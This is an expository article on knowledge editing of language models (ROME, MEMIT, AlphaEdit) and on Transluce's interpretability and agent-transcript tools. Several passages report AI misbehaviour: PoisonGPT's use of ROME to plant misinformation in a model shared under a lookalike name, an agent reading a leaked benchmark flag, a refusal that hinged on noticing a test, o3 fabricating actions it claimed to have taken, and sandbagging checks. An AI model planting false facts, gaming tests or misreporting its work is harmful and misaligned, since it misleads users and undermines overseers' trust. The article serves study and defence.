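The unedited models also do worse on CounterFact+, probably because language models tend to repeat recent text from their input. The edited models should therefore be compared with the unedited ones in the top row. On GPT-J, ROME appears to lower specificity by 4 points on the old test and 30 on the new one. Constrained fine-tuning does better than both of Meng's methods, though it remains much weaker on rewordings. This result is consistent with how ROME works, since it inserts the new value at the subject's last token and attention can carry it from there into whatever follows.

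### Consequences that do not follow

An edit can also change too little. If Lionel Messi moves to another team, the league he plays in may change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark of 5,000 edits to test for such consequences. The editing methods they tested did poorly on most of their criteria.

In *MQuAKE* (2023), Zhong, Wu and colleagues measured the problem with questions that chain two to four facts together. For example, if an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should also change. They used only chains in which GPT-J could already recall every fact, and changed one or more of those facts. They then asked each question in three wordings and counted a correct answer to any of them as a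 success.

Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the questions. After editing with ROME it answered 7.4%, and after MEMIT 7.0%. The edits had mostly worked. After MEMIT, the model could recall every fact in the chain in 91.3% of cases, but it usually failed to combine them to answer the question.

A likely reason is that these edits respond to a subject's name in the text. The question about the prime minister's spouse doesn't name Sunak, so even if the model retrieves his name internally, it may do so too late to look up his wife in the middle layers. If so, letting the model write out its reasoning should help, because his name would then appear in the text. Written reasoning did raise the scores, but only to 19.9% for ROME and 11.8% for MEMIT.

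Both groups found that leaving the weights unchanged worked better. Cohen's group got its best results by stating the new fact in the prompt. Zhong and colleagues stored the edits in an external memory and had the model check its intermediate answers against them.

### Damage from repeated edits

The MEMIT paper had shown that ROME breaks down when applied many times. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) applied up to 1,000 CounterFact edits with ROME and 2,000 with MEMIT, one at a time. Along the way, they repeatedly checked whether new edits worked, whether earlier edits held, and how well the model did on ordinary language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review.

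With ROME, nearly every new edit worked at first, while specificity slowly declined and the model lost some earlier edits. Somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, the model collapsed. It lost almost all the earlier edits and failed at ordinary tasks, and new edits stopped working. MEMIT lasted longer on GPT-J, until about 1,400 edits.

Single "disabling edits" caused ROME's collapse. Each one broke the model even when it was the first edit, and changed the weights about 400 times as much as a normal edit. The team called this a fundamental limitation of ROME. Two months later, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced these edits to an inconsistency in the published code.

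In some places the code used ROME's averaged key $k$, and in others it used the key $k^\circ$ from the bare prompt:

$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v - Wk^\circ)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k^\circ}$$

When the same key $k$ is used throughout, the denominator is $k^\top C^{-1}k$, which is always positive. With two different keys, the denominator can come close to zero, which makes the update very large. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the denominator was 1.25 and $\Lambda$ was $(1.6, 0)$. If the bare key were $(1, -0.2)$ instead of $(1, 1)$, the denominator would be 0.05 and $\Lambda$ would be $(40, 24)$.

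Using the averaged key everywhere removed the sudden collapses. After 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J, the results were:

| Version of ROME | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| Corrected code | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |

Some of ROME's failure in the MEMIT paper's 10,000-edit comparison may therefore have come from the code rather than the method. The low specificity shows that the correction did not stop the gradual damage. According to *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), edits to the facts that had caused the collapses no longer break the model but often fail to change its answer, because a user's prompt, with no text before it, produces a key quite unlike the averaged one. Putting a random snippet before the test prompt brought efficacy to 100%, but generalization reached only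 17% on GPT-2 XL and 33% on GPT-J.

### AlphaEdit

MEMIT penalizes updates that cause errors on old keys. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead allows only updates that have no effect on the keys it is meant to preserve.

Let the columns of $K_0$ be those keys, which the team estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Some directions in the space of possible keys are ones that none of these columns uses. Together they form what Fang's group calls the null space of $K_0$. AlphaEdit finds them from the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ whose eigenvalues are zero, collects those eigenvectors in a matrix $\hat U$, and forms the projection $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$. Multiplying any update $D$ by $P$ removes the part that would affect the preserved keys, so that

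$$(W + DP)K_0 = WK_0$$

Within this constraint, AlphaEdit minimizes three things: the error on the new facts, the disturbance to facts from earlier edits, and the size of the update. The solution is

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

As in MEMIT, $K_1$ holds the new keys and $R$ the changes in output they require. $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits.

For a small example, let $W$ be the identity matrix again and suppose every preserved key points along $(1,0)$. Then $P$ keeps only the second coordinate. To move the output for $k = (1,1)$ from $(1,1)$ to $(3,1)$, with no earlier edits, the formula gives

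$$W + \Delta = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The output for $(1,0)$ does not change. The output for $k$ makes only half of the desired change, to $(2,1)$, because the formula also penalizes large updates. If the preserved keys had used both directions, $P$ would be zero and no edit would be possible.

Real layers only come close to that situation, because their eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. Fang and colleagues treat any eigenvalue up to $10^{-2}$ as zero, so the guarantee is approximate in practice. It also covers only the sampled keys.

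They made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100:

| Editor | Llama 3 8B: efficacy | generalization | specificity | GPT-J: efficacy | generalization | specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 57.5 | 54.2 | 52.1 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

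AlphaEdit's advantage is large on Llama 3 and modest on GPT-J, where MEMIT already did well. Llama 3 still lost more than 21 points of specificity with AlphaEdit, so the projection does not protect everything near an edited fact. General abilities held up better, with Llama 3 keeping its original performance on six language tasks after 3,000 edits. The older methods had brought that performance close to zero by 2,000 edits.

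Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same efficacy, generalization and specificity as the original at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, efficacy had dropped to 48–49% on all four models they tested, about the same as guessing. At 10,000, it had recovered to 97.8% on GPT-J and 69.4% on Llama 3 8B, but not on the other two. This recovery is odd, and they leave open whether it is real for GPT-J. They also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text even when the probability-based scores were excellent, and could not establish whether the edits or the released code caused this.

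AlphaEdit had mixed results on newer models. It reached 99.8% efficacy on Qwen2.5 3B but only 45.3% on Gemma 2 2B. Gemma rescales each MLP layer's output before adding it to the hidden state, which breaks the method's assumption that the effect of a weight change reaches the hidden state without being rescaled. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but that result is hard to interpret because the unedited model already scored close to chance on the same test.

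### Scores under realistic questioning

Most of these scores come from tests in which the model never has to write a full answer and stop. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edits as one would test an ordinary question-answering system. They built a benchmark from three popular question sets, used only questions the model had got wrong, and edited in the right answers one at a time. Six editing methods, which did not include AlphaEdit, averaged 38.5% on Llama 2 7B, compared with about 96% under the usual tests. GRACE, which stores edits in an added module instead of the original weights, lowered the average by scoring only 1.2%. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

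Two practices in earlier testing accounted for most of the inflated scores. One was teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer before the model predicts the next one, so a mistake can't carry over. The other was cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid anything the model wrote after that point. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another answer began correctly with "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

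In a controlled test on Llama 3 8B without task instructions, replacing teacher forcing with normal generation lowered ROME's score from 98.5% to 96.7%. Letting the model generate until it stopped on its own, instead of cutting off its output, lowered the score more, from 95.4% to 47.8%.

After 1,000 edits made one at a time, neither MEMIT nor the corrected ROME got more than 0.2% of the answers right on any of three models, while a version of fine-tuning averaged 40.5%. Corrected ROME achieved 97.9% efficacy on GPT-J after 5,000 edits, but that test used different models and facts, and efficacy counts an edit as successful if the new object is merely more probable than the old one. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in a single batch, as Meng's group had designed it to, but it still scored below 30%.

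Researchers are still building on Meng's approach. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) describes the mainstream method as editing early MLP layers with a key taken at the subject's last token. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (also November 2026) tries to reduce interference by having each edit change fewer components of its target vector. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* studies models that fill in an answer's tokens in varying order, and reports that edits to them become less reliable as the new object gets longer. Including partly filled answers when computing the edit largely solved the problem.

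The evidence still comes mainly from small models. The largest models that Fang's, Yang's and Suresh's groups tested had eight billion parameters, and *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) still uses GPT-J, which dates from 2021.

### Deleting facts and planting false ones

Editing might also be used to remove information, such as personal data or dangerous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested whether facts deleted with editors such as ROME could still be recovered. They counted a deletion as incomplete if the answer appeared in an attacker's short list of candidates. With 20 candidates, attackers who could inspect the model's internals recovered the fact 38% of the time, and those who could only query the model recovered it 29% of the time.

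Narrowing a secret down to 20 guesses can be almost as harmful as revealing it. An edit that stops a model from stating a fact therefore doesn't show that the fact has been erased. Similarly, Hernandez and colleagues found that GPT-J's hidden states often contained the true answer while the model was giving a false one. Patil's group developed a defence that cut recovery of facts through the model's internals from 38% to 2.4%, but a defence they tried against query-only attacks was ineffective. They think defenders may always be catching up with new attacks.

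Repeated editing could also weaken a model's other safeguards. Suresh and Hariharan tested whether models refuse unsafe requests and answer harmless ones that sound unsafe. Llama 3 8B's score held steady until about 5,000 AlphaEdit edits and then fell sharply.

The ROME paper had warned that people could use the method to insert misinformation, and in 2023 the company Mithril Security did so as a demonstration. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe altering GPT-J to give false information on one topic while performing as before on others. According to Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation* (2023), they used ROME. The altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon.

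They uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the lab that made GPT-J. According to the AI Incident Database, the page told users that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but did not tell them that the model would give false answers.

Huynh and Hardouin report that standard benchmarks did not detect the change. This is expected because one altered fact barely affects the score on a benchmark with thousands of questions, and ROME is designed to leave everything else unchanged. A good benchmark score therefore can't show that a downloaded model is the one its developer released. Huynh and Hardouin argue that users need a secure way to trace where a model came from.

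## Meng's work at Transluce (2024–2026)

Since his thesis, Meng has published his research through Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds AI tools for studying other AI systems. He co-wrote one of the reports the lab published on the day it launched in October 2024. Transluce's fundraising page lists its co-founders as Sarah Schwettmann, the chief scientist, and Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive, who also runs an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley. Meng is first author of the 2025 report that introduced Docent, the lab's tool for analysing AI agents. The report lists him as one of its two contacts and gives a Transluce email address for him.

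His current position is less clear. On his website, which seems to be out of date, Meng still lists MIT and his database company, Ember, and calls building databases and understanding neural networks "highly related" problems. Transluce credits its 2026 posts on Docent only to "The Docent Team," so the posts don't show whether he still works on it.

### The lab's argument and its funding

In their founding letter for Transluce, Steinhardt and Schwettmann say that most methods for studying models depend on slow manual work, which doesn't scale to megabytes of activations and a practically endless number of possible prompts. They therefore want to train AI agents to examine this data and explain it to people. They also argue that AI companies shouldn't be the main judges of their own models' safety, because of their commercial interests, and that the tools for judging it should be open so that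 outsiders can check and improve them.

A reader of the letter objected that developers will optimize for any public measure rather than for the quality it is supposed to measure. The objection applies most clearly to fixed tests with a score. Tools for exploring a model are harder to optimize against, though a developer could still train a model until a given tool stopped flagging it. If Transluce ran its tests as a service, it would at least know how many attempts a developer had made.

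Transluce depends partly on donations from employees of the companies it studies. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. These shares count only people who worked for a developer when they gave. The lab received nothing from the companies themselves, and as of November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations. It refuses funding that would give a donor editorial control, and it bars staff from evaluating a developer if they work for it or have a significant financial interest in it. These rules address direct influence, but the lab still depends on donors at two companies for more than a third of its income.

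### Descriptions for every neuron

Geva and colleagues had graduate students interpret 160 MLP keys by hand. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of work for all 458,752 MLP neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. Meng was the third of six authors. A neuron's activation on a token is a single number, like the coefficient that Geva's group attached to each value. This number can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the team generated two descriptions of each neuron, one for each sign.

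1. The team ran Llama on a large collection of chats and web pages and saved the excerpts on which each neuron was most active.
2. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini, the explainer, read 10 to 20 of these excerpts and proposed a description. It did this 25 times per neuron, with varying excerpts.
3. Another model, the simulator, received only a description $h$ and some new text $d$, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token.
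4. The team kept the description whose predictions $\sigma(d \mid h)$ correlated best with the real activations $\phi(d)$.

For one neuron in the last layer, one candidate description, "mentions of stability, reliability" and similar ideas, scored only 0.08, while another that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The neuron was apparently responding to spelling, which a person skimming the excerpts might well miss.

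The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for those the researchers wrote by hand. The comparison somewhat favours the automatic descriptions, because the team had chosen each one for its score with a simulator of this kind. Describing every neuron in the model would cost around $21,000, at about 4.6 cents each. Choi and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit. The descriptions come from the text that activates a neuron most, so they may not cover lower activations, which sometimes also influence the model's answer.

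The lab's Monitor interface, released the same day, uses these descriptions to let people search for neurons by meaning, group related ones and change their activations. One reader of the founding letter tried it after Llama answered that there are zero rs in "berry". Monitor showed active clusters of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered that there are two. Turning off a group of neurons on an irrelevant topic had also fixed another well-known mistake, the claim that 9.8 is less than 9.11.

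The rupee explanation is plausible, and the corrected answer supports it. But one success doesn't show what else those neurons do or whether suppressing them would help with other words. As with ROME, a successful change also doesn't necessarily show where the error arose.

### Docent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns, using tools such as a command line. Its scaffold is the software that connects the model to its tools. A single agent transcript can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and most benchmarks score it only as a pass or a fail.

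Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Docent*, argue that too much gets lost this way. An agent may fail because its environment is broken, or pass because someone left the answer where it could find it. It may also behave in ways nobody thought to measure. Researchers could discover all this by reading the transcripts, but 100 tasks with ten attempts each produce millions of tokens, and few people will read that much to find a handful of broken tasks. Meng had tackled a related problem at the company Gantry in 2022, leading work on an algorithm that searches for the parts of a dataset on which a model does badly.

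Docent summarizes each transcript and lets the user search the whole collection with a question in ordinary language. A language model reads the transcripts and picks out the passages that match. If there are many matches, Docent can sort them into categories. It first extracts a short description of how each transcript matches the question. A large model then proposes categories, a smaller model assigns the descriptions to them, and Docent adjusts the categories to reduce overlaps and gaps.

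The user can also test an explanation by changing what happened. Docent saves snapshots of the agent's virtual machine during a run, so a user can return to an earlier step, edit a message or a piece of code, and let the agent continue from there. Causal tracing works similarly, but it changes a hidden state instead of a line in a transcript. Because agents vary from run to run, one success after an edit is weaker evidence than the averages Meng's group used for tracing.

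### What Meng's group found in the transcripts

InterCode is a set of beginner-level cybersecurity exercises in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text, the flag. GPT-4o had a solve rate of 68.6% across 79 tasks, with five attempts at each. Meng's group used Docent to sort the reasons the agent got stuck, and noticed that many attempts involved missing software. They then used Docent to sort the missing tools by type. After they installed 14 packages and turned on network access, the solve rate rose to 78%.

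In its short summary, Transluce attributes this gain to the packages alone. But the network change was made at the same time, and it mattered too, since at least one task required a download that the agent couldn't make without the network. People use tasks like these to assess how dangerous AI could be in cyberattacks, as the summary also notes, so a broken environment makes a model look safer than it is.

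The agent still failed eleven tasks in all five attempts. Meng's group checked them by hand and found that four were broken. Two required the agent to look at an image, which the scaffold didn't allow. Another had the wrong answer recorded, and the last required finding the owner of an internet address that had since changed owners.

They got the agent through five of the remaining seven with hints or edits. One was a code-breaking task using RSA encryption. The agent receives $e$, $N$ and $C = M^e \bmod N$, and has to find the message $M$. It also learns that $M^e$ is not much larger than $N$. Since

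$$M^e = C + kN$$

for some small whole number $k$, it can simply try $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ until the right-hand side is a perfect $e$-th power. With $e = 3$, $N = 55$ and $C = 9$, the first try gives $9 + 55 = 64 = 4^3$, so $M = 4$. GPT-4o didn't write down this equation on its own, but did so and solved the task when told to "rewrite the formula".

Other tasks took more help. On one, the researchers edited the agent's code three times because the agent kept relying on variables that disappear between commands. On another, they searched the web for the solution and told the agent where to look. Because of this help, the five successes don't mean that GPT-4o could nearly do the tasks alone, but they do show what was missing in each case, whether a piece of mathematics, a habit of checking suspicious files or a working memory of the rules.

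Using Docent, Meng's group also found a score that was too high. They searched for "unintended shortcuts" in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs on Cybench, a harder set of exercises. In one task, the agent was supposed to attack a blogging service but had read the flag from a setup file accidentally left accessible. When the group removed the flag from what the agent saw, the agent failed all ten attempts.

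In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will assist with harmful requests, an error message exposed a folder named "harmful_tools". Claude then refused to plagiarize a short story. After the team renamed the folder "tools" and resumed the run, Claude no longer refused. This is a single case, but it suggests that the refusal depended on a clue that this was a test, which is a serious problem for a benchmark meant to predict behaviour outside tests.

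### When a language model is the judge

Many of these findings began with a language model's reading of a transcript, which can be wrong. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that Docent's summaries "often contain false positives" and planned to add automatic checks. They independently checked their best findings by rerunning the agent, and either the solve rate went up or the agent failed without the leaked flag.

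Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) used a simpler check, counting how often runs timed out. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 36.9% on it, below the 43.4% of its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex. The Docent team ran the benchmark again and found a larger gap of 11.4 percentage points. They then paired each failed run with a successful run by the other model on the same task and had a language model explain the difference. The prompt didn't mention a time limit, and the explanations suggested that GPT-5.1 Codex often ran out of time while installing large packages or training models. The team counted the timeouts and confirmed that it timed out in 49% of runs, against 29% for its predecessor.

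On tasks where neither model timed out, the newer one led by 7 points, so the team concluded that timeouts probably explain the regression. This seems right, but excluding tasks with timeouts also excludes many of the long tasks. A rerun with a longer time limit would show more directly how much of the gap is due to timeouts.

Users increasingly have a coding agent, such as Claude Code, write the whole analysis. According to Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), such agents may misread data, make unjustified assumptions or pick convenient examples, and the final answer doesn't reveal these errors. Docent now has the agent submit a plan made up of query steps, which select and group data, and reading steps, which give the selected text to a language model with a fixed question. A person can inspect the plan before it runs, and the readings cite the passages they rely on.

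In the lab's demonstration, a query picked 200 successful runs from SWE-rebench, a programming benchmark, and GPT-5.5 rated each from 1 to 10 for signs of cheating. Anyone who doubts a high rating can check its citations. Cheating that the model misses is harder to find, because people have little reason to open a transcript with a low rating. Users can also tell their coding agent to approve plans automatically, which removes the human review before the analysis runs.

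The question may also be unclear. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a speaker from Transluce points out that even people find it hard to agree on what counts as sycophancy. A model given one definition can apply it consistently to thousands of transcripts and still measure something that many people wouldn't call sycophancy.

Docent is widely used despite these problems. Transluce reports that more than 25 organizations have used it, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the evaluator METR, and that it contributed to Claude 4's pre-release safety analysis. Neel Nanda, whose work with Zhang had questioned the noise used in causal tracing, called Docent influential in a comment encouraging donations. Docent builds on evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which describes its own transcript tool in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*.

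### Other research at the lab

Docent helps people study behaviour that has already occurred. In October 2024, Xiang Lisa Li, Neil Chowdhury and colleagues introduced investigator agents, which are models trained to find prompts that bring out a particular behaviour in another model. In 2025 Chowdhury, Schwettmann, Steinhardt and Daniel Johnson used reinforcement learning to search for rare behaviours that can arise in realistic conversations. They found, for example, that some open-weight models encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-looking prompts.

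In April 2025 the lab reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model persistently made up actions it said it had taken to fulfil users' requests. According to Chowdhury's publication list, the authors were Chowdhury, Johnson, Vincent Huang, Steinhardt and Schwettmann, but not Meng.

Other projects train models to do the explaining. Transluce's *Research* page lists *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* from November 2025, and the lab has since made this kind of training a main line of its work. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes a model that answers questions about another model by predicting the results of experiments on it. Each question first becomes a short program. To check for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in tests, the program generates 20 tasks and gives each to the model twice, once with a label saying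 that it is a safety evaluation. A judge model rates the answers from 0 to 10, and the program computes

$$\text{gap} = \text{mean rating without the label} - \text{mean rating with it}$$

The oversight model then has to predict which kinds of task produce a gap above 1.5. Steinhardt argues that the training data "can never be 'wrong'", because running the program always gives the true result. But if the judge rates badly, or if the label makes a model more cautious rather than deliberately worse, the program's result won't measure sandbagging, and the oversight model will learn to predict something else.

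In November 2026 Transluce agreed to send staff to OpenAI for six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game a task's scoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms. The staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce. It also approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce has editorial control of its report but can't publish results about internal-only models. It can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.
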